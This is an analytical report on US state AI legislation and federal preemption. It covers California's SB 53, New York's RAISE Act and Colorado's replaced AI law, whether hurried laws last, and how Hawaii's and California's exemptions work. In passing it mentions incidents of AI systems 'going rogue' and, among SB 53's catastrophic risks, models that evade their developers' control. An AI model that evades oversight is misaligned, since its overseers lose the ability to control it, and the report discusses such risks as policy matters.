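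No sponsor or governor appears to have said publicly that they hurried a bill to beat a federal deadline, though some did talk about influence. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she presented it as building on California's law and creating a shared benchmark among the leading technology states. OpenAI made a similar argument when it endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier ones. The company called the approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the whole market follows, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains.

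State legislators have mostly urged Congress to reject preemption outright. After the Senate dropped the moratorium, state policymakers said they remained on guard against another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). In June 2026, more than 200 lawmakers of both parties from 42 states asked Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws. They warned that companies would use the June draft in court against state laws it was not meant to preempt, Route Fifty reported.

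### Writing laws with preemption in mind

A state can write a law that defers to federal rules. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule on reporting safety incidents that is at least as strict as the state's. Developers can then meet the state duty by following the federal rule. This makes a conflict between the two less likely, which weakens an argument for implied preemption. The provision would not protect SB 53 from an express ban such as the FRONTIER Act's, if that ban covers existing laws.

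States have also given many of their AI laws late start dates. Colorado's replacement law and New York's frontier rules begin in January 2027, Connecticut's rules on disclosing AI in hiring begin in October 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The delays give companies time to prepare and spare states some enforcement costs if Congress preempts the laws before they start. But if Congress exempted only laws "in effect" by a date in the next few months, these laws would not be protected. The number of late start dates suggests that legislators are not planning for such a cutoff.

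One start date did move earlier. California passed two bills on independent checks of AI systems, and Newsom ordered officials to have the framework ready by May 2027. An earlier start is one sign of a rush to regulate, but MultiState's *Weekly Updates* links the faster work on audits to a researcher's resignation and to incidents of AI systems going rogue.

A state might also avoid AI-specific wording. The 2025 moratorium seemed to spare laws that treat AI and other tools alike, such as bans on unfair business practices, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (2025). The attorneys general of California and New Jersey had already published guidance in January 2025 on how existing state laws apply to AI. Maryland's new ban on surveillance pricing, meaning prices based on a shopper's personal data, also targets a practice that does not depend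 on AI. There is little sign that Maryland's legislators chose this approach to escape preemption, since concern about the cost of living drove such bills.

The best evidence that federal pressure shaped state laws is the subjects states chose. In 2026 states passed many laws on child safety and data centers, two subjects that Trump's order had largely left to them. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from two in 2025. Legislators may have moved toward subjects they thought were safe from preemption, much as some states turned to truck platooning when Congress was considering preemption for self-driving cars.

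Brennen acknowledges that both subjects would probably have drawn attention without the order. NYU's report on 2025 supports that view, because it predicted a focus on AI and children's safety when Trump had considered an executive order but not yet issued one.

### Other reasons for the growth

Harm to chatbot users alone explains much of the legislation. States acted after widely reported cases linked companion chatbots to self-harm and suicide. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states in 2026. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed such laws and Democrats controlled six, so the push did not come only from Trump's opponents.

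States have also copied each other's chatbot laws. Most of these laws build on the ones California and New York passed in 2025, which require operators to warn users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of self-harm. Illinois based its frontier law on those of the same two states and added audits. Starting from another state's text saves legislators time in writing a bill. In the earlier model, this reduces the effort needed to pass a law, so the number of laws can grow even if the chance of preemption stays the same.

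Elections have encouraged states to pass AI laws. Thirty-one states have regulated political deepfakes since 2019, according to MultiState, and many of those laws apply in the 90 days before a vote. In 2026 candidates found that voters liked AI regulation. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, told Politico that lawmakers took up the issue as polls turned more negative. MultiState had suggested in December 2025 that state lawmakers might become more aggressive in the midterm year to distance themselves from an unpopular president. If so, Trump's order may have prompted some bills while deterring others, and a yearly total would reflect only the net effect.

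States have also spent years preparing, and by one count 31 have set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, cite research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. In Route Fifty's *State interest in AI regulations unlikely to die down soon, expert says* (2025), an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures said that states propose so many AI bills because there is no federal policy, as they did with privacy. By that explanation, the lack of a federal law leads states to pass their own, whether or not Congress is threatening to preempt them.

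### What a real test would need

The counts can give some evidence about deterrence but almost none about how states would respond to a cutoff date. The evidence on deterrence is also incomplete. For example, the Virginia report describes lawmakers' caution but doesn't give the number of bills abandoned.

In July 2026, the FRONTIER Act may have given states an incentive to pass laws early, because one reading of the word "new" in the act would spare state laws passed before it was signed. Few legislatures were still meeting by then. California passed its audit bills about five weeks after the sponsors introduced the act, but its legislative session had begun in January.

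A rise in state AI laws in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the threat of preemption, because other changes could also explain it. The legislatures of Texas and the three other states that skip even-numbered years will meet again, and Texas legislators have already filed more than 30 AI bills for the session that opens on January 12. In November, voters flipped more than 500 legislative seats to Democrats, who gained full control of six more states. MultiState expects stronger AI safety laws to follow in several states. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that the technology industry also expects states to stay active in 2027 and beyond.

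If Congress announces a cutoff date next year in a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most chatbot rules to the states, any rush by states to beat it should speed up audit bills but not chatbot bills.

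## Do technology laws passed against a deadline last?

A hurried law does a state less harm if legislators can fix it afterwards, as they can in the earlier model. Four technology laws offer some evidence on this: California's privacy law of 2018, Colorado's AI law of 2024, and the frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted in 2025. They took between a week and eight months to pass, and two never took effect in their original form.

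### What it means for a law to last

The simplest measure of durability is how many years a law has been in force without repeal. The number and kind of amendments also matter, because years in force don't distinguish a law that legislators left alone from one they rebuilt several times. Some amendments correct drafting mistakes, some add duties, and some remove the law's central rule. Delays to the start date can mean that legislators want to change a law but can't agree how. Two further measures are whether courts block the law and whether other governments copy it.

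A law can last without being good. In *Interest groups and the durability of law*, Levmore argues that lawmakers and interest groups benefit when their laws last. Levmore says this is why they prefer spending programs to regulation, since later lawmakers have no reason to dismantle what a program has already built. A regulation may also last because it requires little of the companies it covers. Frequent amendments could mean that the original law was poor or that legislators are keeping it up to date.

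### California's privacy law

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a ballot initiative on consumer privacy. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day to take an initiative off the November ballot. On June 21 legislators put the new text into an existing bill, AB 375. Both houses passed it unanimously a week later, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

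Many technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, which would have let people sue over more kinds of violations. The legislature could also amend the bill freely after passing it, whereas it can change a law passed by California voters only as far as the voters have allowed. Companies that didn't get what they wanted in June could therefore seek amendments later.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gave people the right to learn what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It did not take effect until January 1, 2020, so legislators had 18 months to correct it. Brown signed the first amendments in September 2018, less than three months after he signed the act. These fixed drafting errors and gave the attorney general more time before enforcement began. In October 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several more, one of which temporarily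 exempted most data about employees and job applicants.

Mactaggart thought industry would keep trying to weaken the law and returned to the ballot in 2020. About 56 percent of voters approved an expansion that added a right to correct personal data, limited the use of sensitive data and created the state's privacy agency. The measure also restricted the legislature's power to weaken the law. Most of the changes took effect in 2023. That year a trial court delayed enforcement of the agency's new regulations, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in early 2024.

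The state is still filling in the details. Its rules on software that makes significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, begin on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that they "give real substance to what was essentially a placeholder" in the privacy law. A business that uses such software without human involvement must tell people in advance and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

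The law has been in force for almost seven years, and the biggest change to it was an expansion. Its influence on other states' privacy laws is harder to judge, because many of them follow the Washington State model instead.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's law lost much of its support after it passed. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill, SB 24-205, in April 2024. It took a similar approach to a Connecticut bill that failed the same spring. The Senate passed it on May 3 and the House on May 8 (Workforce Bulletin), the last day of the session (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*).

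Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations," as he told legislators in a letter, and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect 20 months later, on February 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that Polis also asked industry leaders to help "fine tune the provisions" in the meantime. That June, state leaders publicly promised to revise it.

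#### The delay and the court stay

Colorado legislators needed more than 20 months to revise the state's AI law. They could not agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. A state working group published a framework for a new law on March 17, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*.

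On April 9 xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, arguing that it would force developers to change their models' output to match viewpoints the state preferred. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists claims based on the First Amendment, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first action against a state AI law under Trump's executive order.

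The court delayed enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law without ruling on any of these claims. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because the legislature was about to rewrite the law, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The state also can't penalize violations that occur before then.

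#### The narrower law

The replacement passed even faster than the original. Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and the legislature passed it on May 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House approved it 57 to 6, the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
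| Main approach | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Disclosure when software materially influences a decision about a person |
| Companies that build the software | Duty of care, plus documentation and reports of discrimination risks | Documentation of intended uses, training data and known limits |
| Companies that use it | Duty of care, impact assessments, risk management programs and notices | Notices, and an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision |
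| Rights of the person affected | Correct data and appeal | Correct data and ask for human review |
| Start date | February 1, then June 30, 2026, but it never began | January 1, 2027 |

The new law removed the duty of care for both groups of companies, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when software influences a decision, and the new act sets out how to divide fault between the developer and the user.

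*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the replacement to complaints from industry and the federal government. But according to LexBlog, the effort to amend the law began before Trump's order. The lawsuit and the June start date therefore probably affected when legislators acted more than whether they acted.

The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, criticizes the new act for exempting many industries likely to use this software and for not letting individuals sue. The 2024 law did not let them sue either, so the main protection lost was the duty of care. If the new act lasts longer than the old one, one reason may be that it requires less.

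Even the new act may not be enforceable right away. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, wants the act's duties to begin at least 12 months after the state publishes its final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says that Weiser's office kept the January 1 date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request an injunction, and the April stay also covers the new act. If xAI requests one, enforcement will probably begin well after January 1.

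### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law took longer to write and replaced a bill that had failed. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, maintain the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it that August. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether companies used them in risky settings.

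Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Its final report, in June 2025, favored public disclosure, reporting of safety incidents, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January with whistleblower protections, and in July he expanded it to include disclosure and incident reporting. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

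The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include cyberattacks, models that evade their developers' control, and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026).

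Developers must also protect employees who raise safety concerns and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 dropped the general duty of care, the required audit and the shutdown requirement, which were the strictest parts of SB 1047. The slower process produced a law that Newsom would sign, but supporters of the earlier bill could reasonably consider it weaker than SB 1047.

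SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so its 11 months of operation are little evidence of how long it will last. The New York and Illinois laws and the House's June draft already use much of its framework, but it could end sooner if Congress copies it, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend to displace SB 53. The law also requires the state to review its definitions regularly, so future amendments would not necessarily mean the original was badly written.

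### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, as its session was ending, about three months after the bill was introduced. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

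Governors of New York often sign a bill after legislators agree to change it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way in December 2025, and the legislature made the agreed changes in early 2026. The changes removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the original text with language close to SB 53's. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of spending on training, created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and set the start date at January 1, 2027.

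New York kept some differences from California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and requires large developers to file information about their ownership and business with the state.

Hochul said the changes were meant to create a common benchmark with California. Technology companies had also lobbied against the original bill, and matching California's text gave them much of what they wanted. The result doesn't show whether the benchmark or the lobbying mattered more.

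Legislators rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, but they had agreed to the changes before Hochul signed it. The rewrite was the last stage of the original bargaining, so counting it as an amendment would be a misleading sign of instability. In California, where the governor can only sign or veto a bill like this, that bargaining has to happen before the vote or after a veto.

### Does speed predict later change?

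| Law | Time from introduction to passage | What happened next | Time in force by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy law | One week for the final text | Amended in 2018 and 2019, then expanded by voters in 2020 | Almost seven years |
| Colorado AI law of 2024 | Four weeks | Delayed, then repealed and replaced | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Three months | Rewritten under an agreement made before signing | None |
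| California's SB 53 | Eight months, after the veto of SB 1047 | Copied by New York and Illinois | 11 months |

The law that legislators passed fastest has lasted longest, so speed alone does not explain why some laws lasted longer than others. Support after passage probably mattered more. Mactaggart could take the privacy law back to voters if the legislature weakened it, whereas the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor in Colorado all agreed that Colorado's law needed changes.

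The time a bill spends in a legislature is also a poor measure of how much work went into it. The California privacy law took many of its provisions from an initiative Mactaggart's group had already drafted. Colorado's replacement passed in 11 days, but the working group had published its framework six weeks before the bill was introduced.

Utah Data Points' *How rushed was HB 477, the GRAMA bill?* reports that a typical Utah bill took 26.2 days from introduction to final vote between 2008 and 2011. HB 477, a 2011 bill that limited public access to government records, took about three days, faster than 95.8 percent of the others. After public protests, the legislature repealed it within weeks.

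That case looks like strong evidence against haste. A study of all fast bills could still make speed look harmless, because many of them are routine. Of the 21 other Utah bills that passed within three days that year, 12 were mostly connected with the budget, five were minor resolutions and one had already gone through the process under another number, leaving three comparable to HB 477. Utah's regular session lasts only 45 days, so 26 days is a poor standard for states with longer sessions.

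#### Research on why laws change

The closest large study is about preparation more than speed. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) examines more than 2,500 laws enacted in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. It uses event history analysis to track how long each law lasted before its first change and before later ones. Laws that underwent an impact assessment, a formal study of a proposal's likely effects, were less likely to change. The predicted difference was largest when control of the government shifted to parties with different views.

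Brenner and Fazekas interpret this mostly as an association, and its strength varied by country. Governments may choose to assess the bills they already handle most carefully, in which case the assessment itself would explain less of the difference. They also suggest that a long passage through parliament could make later changes less likely, because it allows more deliberation, or more likely, because it can mean that the law is contested. California's route to SB 53 involved both deliberation and dispute.

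Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant laws passed by Congress were less durable when made by diverse coalitions than by strong, unified ones. They attribute much of the difference to divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate when a law passes. These factors can't explain why Colorado's law failed and California's lasted, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states when the four laws passed. Neither study isolates the effect of a deadline.

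### Repair and its limits

All three states could change what they had passed. California corrected mistakes within three months and added new rights two years later. Colorado replaced its law before any company had to comply, and New York turned a disputed bill into one that closely matched another state's. If Congress had exempted California's law from preemption only as it stood in June 2018, the exemption would not have covered the right to correct data, which voters added in 2020.

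The freedom to amend does not guarantee a better law. In the earlier model, companies may block repairs to a hasty law because they like its loopholes. In Colorado, companies asked for changes because the hasty law was strict. Legislators had already failed once to agree on amendments, and the approaching start date pressured them to accept a narrower version. A hasty law with gaps may therefore be harder to strengthen than a strict one is to weaken, at least when the regulated companies have more influence than the people the law protects.

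Legislators who repair a law before it takes effect also lose the chance to see how it works in practice. Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 rules before anyone had to follow them, so they did not learn how much discrimination the rules would have prevented or what they would have cost. California could draw on companies' experience with its privacy law for most of the later amendments.

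None of the deadlines or delays came from a federal cutoff date. California's legislature was trying to meet the state's date for withdrawing an initiative, while Colorado's faced the end of its session and later its own law's start date. Hochul had to decide on the bills left from the 2025 session, and SB 53 followed the usual legislative calendar. Trump's executive order and the xAI lawsuit put pressure on Colorado, but neither set a date by which a law had to exist to survive. Colorado also moved its law's start date twice, from February to June 2026 and then to January 2027, which no state could do with a cutoff set by Congress.

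## What happens to a protected law afterwards, and can states still experiment?

Colorado, California and New York could fix their technology laws because no federal exemption limited what they could change. Hawaii has lacked that freedom since 1983, when Congress exempted its health insurance law from preemption but held it close to its 1974 form. For vehicle emissions, by contrast, Congress lets California keep writing new standards and ask the federal government for permission to enforce them.

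### Hawaii's frozen health law

In 1974 Hawaii began requiring employers to insure most people who worked at least 20 hours a week for four weeks in a row. The employer had to pay at least half of the premium, and the employee's share could not exceed 1.5 percent of wages. Congress passed ERISA, the federal benefits law, the same year.

Standard Oil of California sued when Hawaii tried to enforce a 1976 amendment to its Prepaid Health Care Act that required health plans to cover treatment for drug and alcohol abuse. In *Standard Oil Co. of California v. Agsalud* (1977), a federal district court held that ERISA preempted the whole act. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the ruling in 1980, and the Supreme Court did so in 1981.

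Congress then had to decide which version of the act to bring back. In 1980 the Senate proposed exempting the act as it stood on January 1, 1979, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Multiemployer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1980* (1980), but the House version had no exemption. The 1979 date would probably have saved the drug and alcohol coverage and a 1978 amendment. The exemption Congress passed in 1983 covered the act as it stood on September 2, 1974, the day ERISA became law, so it left out both.

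Hawaii soon tested how much it could change the act under the clause that allows amendments for its "effective administration". The 1978 amendment had extended the state's minimum standards to union-negotiated health plans, which the 1974 text did not cover. In 1983 the state told hotel employers to make their union plans comply. Those plans offered good benefits, but employees had to work 260 hours in a calendar quarter to qualify, so some people whom state law would have covered had no insurance.

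The state argued that the 1978 amendment only clarified the original act. The court in *Council of Hawaii Hotels v. Agsalud* disagreed. It read "effective administration" strictly and noted that Congress could have chosen a 1978 date if it had wanted to protect the amendment. Under this reading, Hawaii can presumably change its forms and inspection procedures, but not whom the act covers or what it requires of employers. A 1991 Senate bill, indexed in the Congressional Record's *Hawaii Prepaid Health Care Act*, would have excluded the act from ERISA, but the 1974 limit is still in the U.S. Code.

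The limit on employees' contributions has become worse for employers over time. An employee who earns $40,000 a year can pay at most $600, or 1.5 percent of wages. If insurance costs $1,200, the employer and the employee split it evenly. If it costs $8,000, the employer pays $7,400, or more than 92 percent. As long as premiums rise faster than wages, the employer's share keeps growing, and the state can't change the percentage to share the cost differently.

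The economists Thomas Buchmueller, John DiNardo and Robert Valletta found that the act increased insurance coverage but also led Hawaii's employers to rely more on people working under 20 hours a week, whom the act does not cover. Another legislature might respond by lowering the threshold, but Hawaii's would need Congress's permission.

The required benefits have held up better, because the 1974 act did not list them in full. It measures a plan against the plans with the most subscribers in the state, so the standard can change as those plans do, even though Congress later stopped Hawaii's legislators from updating it.

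#### Why no other state could copy it

The exemption names only Hawaii's act. Another state that passed the same text would get no protection, because ERISA displaces state laws that "now or hereafter" relate to employee benefit plans. Congress declared in the 1983 law that the exemption set no precedent for other states. In 2007 the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland law that required very large employers to spend a minimum share of payroll on health care or pay the state the difference.

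San Francisco worked around the problem by requiring employers to spend a minimum amount on health care but letting them pay into a city program instead of setting up or changing their own benefit plans. A district court blocked the spending requirement in 2007. The Ninth Circuit let the city go ahead and then ruled in its favor, as Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Holds that San Francisco Health Care Security Ordinance is Not* explains. State insurance legislators proposed a more direct solution in NCOIL's *ERISA 1144 Waiver Proposal* (2018), which would let states seek waivers from ERISA, but Congress has not adopted it.

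### California's living exemption

California regulated car pollution before Congress did. In 1959 its legislature ordered the state health department to set exhaust standards, and during the 1960s the state wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards. In 1967 members of Congress at first favored preempting all 50 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). California's delegation negotiated an exception by pointing to the state's severe smog and its head start in controlling it.

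The resulting law, now part of the Clean Air Act, bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. But EPA must waive the bar for any state that had adopted such standards "prior to March 30, 1966", and only California had. The law passed in November 1967, almost 20 months after the cutoff date, so no other state could still qualify.

The date determines which state is eligible, not what that state may do afterwards. California can therefore regulate pollutants and technologies that nobody was regulating in 1966. It gets permission in four steps:

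1. The California Air Resources Board adopts a standard and determines that the state's standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones.
2. The board asks EPA for a waiver. EPA publishes a notice, holds a hearing and takes written comments.
3. EPA grants the waiver unless it finds that the state's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements for federal vehicle standards, such as giving carmakers enough time.
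4. California can then enforce the standard.

In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., put the burden of proof on those who oppose a California emissions waiver. By contrast, the states that petitioned to keep regulating mobile phone rates had to prove their own case, and all of them lost. California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967, some of them only to confirm that an earlier waiver covered a new rule. Before 2025, EPA had denied one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

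Congress widened the exemption in 1977 by allowing standards to be compared "in the aggregate" (U.S. Code, 2021), which lets California accept a looser limit on one pollutant in return for a tighter limit on another. Congress also let other states adopt California's standards without asking EPA. Under *42 USC 7507*, a state's standards must be identical to California's, both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins, and the adopting state must have a federally approved plan for meeting air quality standards.

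By April 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the country and 25 percent of new heavy vehicles.

#### What California did with the power

Some of California's rules later became national. The state required onboard diagnostics, the system that turns on a dashboard light when emission controls fail, starting with 1988 models. Federal rules later required a more advanced version in new cars nationwide. New cars now pollute far less than those of the 1960s, but federal standards also became stricter over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to California.

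California has also corrected its mistakes. In 1990 it required 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, and 10 percent by 2003. Battery technology did not improve fast enough, so in 1996 the state dropped the targets for the years before 2003, and it revised the rest several times. If Congress had frozen the 1990 rule, California could have kept an unworkable requirement or stopped enforcing it, but it could not have replaced it with a better one. The 2022 version would have required 35 percent of new cars sold to be zero-emission in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035.

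### Congress revokes three waivers

A living exemption needs repeated federal approval, and each approval gives opponents a chance to stop it. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act against California's vehicle waivers. That 1996 law lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber. Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) explains that the agency may not then issue a new rule in "substantially the same form". Amending the Clean Air Act would normally have taken 60 votes in the Senate.

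The three resolutions, which President Trump signed on June 12, 2025, rescinded EPA's waivers for the new car rule, a similar rule for trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the Congressional Review Act did not cover waivers, because they saw a waiver as a decision on one state's request, not a rule. Congress left California's power to seek waivers in place, but EPA could now refuse any request that resembled the canceled ones.

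California and ten other states sued the same day. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they mainly claimed that EPA had relabeled the waivers as rules only so that Congress could use the fast procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives argued in a brief that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to set its own procedures. California meanwhile issued emergency rules, which Pillsbury describes as a response to the resolutions and the lawsuit.

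The states may lose. After a February 2026 hearing on the government's motion to dismiss, Law360's *State of California et al v United States of America et al* reported that the judge appeared open to rejecting at least some claims and saw "a significant challenge" for them. In July the Ninth Circuit ruled that groups representing carmakers and dealers could join the case, which was still pending in early November. The waivers remain revoked.

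#### The six older waivers

EPA then turned to waivers that had been in place for years. On June 12, 2026, it sent Congress four more: the 2009 waiver for greenhouse gases from cars, the original waiver for an earlier clean car program, that waiver's 2022 reinstatement, and a waiver for small engines such as those in lawn mowers. EPA (2026) said earlier administrations should have submitted them as rules. In July it sent two more, for pollution from ships in port and harbor craft.

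California won a preliminary injunction on September 2. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that the order requires EPA to withdraw or correct its reclassifications and give them no effect. Ann Carlson, a UCLA law professor, explains the reasoning in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*. If an agency could escape court review by calling any decision a rule, it could send Congress individual licenses too.

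Carlson cautions that the ruling may not help with the 2025 revocation, because a judge may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision. The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026). Senate Republicans supported the appeal in November, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers under the fast procedure (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026).

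Hawaii has avoided fights like these because its exemption is written into ERISA and needs no further federal decision. Opponents would have to persuade Congress to amend the statute. The exemption is therefore more secure than California's, but it gives Hawaii much less room to act.

### Are states good laboratories?

The usual argument for letting states keep legislating comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice, and Brandeis objected that a state should be able to serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Other states can then copy the policies that work.

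Congress had similar reasons for sparing California. Representative John Moss called the state's efforts "a unique laboratory" for pollution controls. In the September ruling, *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell quotes a comment from the same debate that "the United States as a whole will benefit" from California's more advanced standards.

Carlson thinks this image leaves out the federal government's role. In a 2009 article, *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, she argued that some of the most innovative state climate policies came from repeated rounds of lawmaking at both levels of government. Congress had singled out one state, or a group of states, as a kind of super-regulator. The chosen state or group acted, the federal government responded, and the state or group then went further.

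Greenhouse gas standards for cars followed this pattern. California passed the first state law requiring them in 2002, and EPA refused a waiver in 2008 but granted one in 2009. In 2010 the federal government adopted national standards, and California agreed to accept cars that met them. California later adopted stricter rules for newer models. If Carlson is right, states innovate partly because a federal law gives them a protected role and a federal agency that can take up their ideas. A state whose law is frozen can go through this exchange only once, because it can't change the law in response to what it or the federal government has learned.

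#### Three objections

Companies bear the cost of state experiments. A carmaker that had to build a different car for each state would lose much of the benefit of mass production, so in 1967 Congress preempted every state except California, limiting carmakers to two sets of standards. This kept design costs down, but disputes over which standards apply can still be expensive. National Law Review notes that the 2025 resolutions raised immediate questions about rules that truck makers had been preparing to meet for the 2026 model year.

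A large state can also impose its choices on people who can't vote there. When companies find it cheaper to build one product for everyone, they may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. AFPM (2026), a trade group for refiners, warns that letting California regulate ships could encourage other coastal states to do the same. This objection is weaker where each state decides for itself whether to copy California, and 32 states had not done so by April 2025. Some states have also challenged California's special status as unequal treatment. The objection is stronger for AI because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide. A state rule about how to train that model would affect users everywhere, whereas Brandeis thought a state could experiment without risk to the others.

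States may also learn little from one another. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that state politicians have weak incentives to take risks, since other states can wait and copy a successful policy, while the first state bears the losses if it fails. But in 2006 the political scientist Craig Volden found some evidence of learning. States were more likely to copy children's health insurance programs from states that had succeeded in covering more poor children.

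The technology laws in this history give mixed evidence on how well states learn from experiments. Other states copied California's credit freezes, but Arizona collected too little data on self-driving cars to compare with California's, and Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone could see how it worked. States learn most when they can measure a law's results and change the law in response. Preemption with a frozen exemption keeps even the state that ran the experiment from changing its law, and keeps other states from using what it learned.

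### Freezing an AI law

AI laws are especially vulnerable to a freeze because many use technical thresholds, such as SB 53's 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators use this measure because developers can count operations before they release a model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations.

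Suppose a state law requires safety reports on every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress exempts the law as it reads today. Suppose also that a model now needs 10²⁶ operations to be able to help with a major cyberattack, and that training becomes three times as efficient each year. These figures are invented. A developer would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the same ability after one year, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is less than 4 percent of the threshold.

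| Model | Training operations | Equivalent at today's efficiency | Can help with a major cyberattack | Must file reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, today | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| General model from a startup, in three years | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| Model that only makes videos, in three years | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Not comparable | No | Yes |

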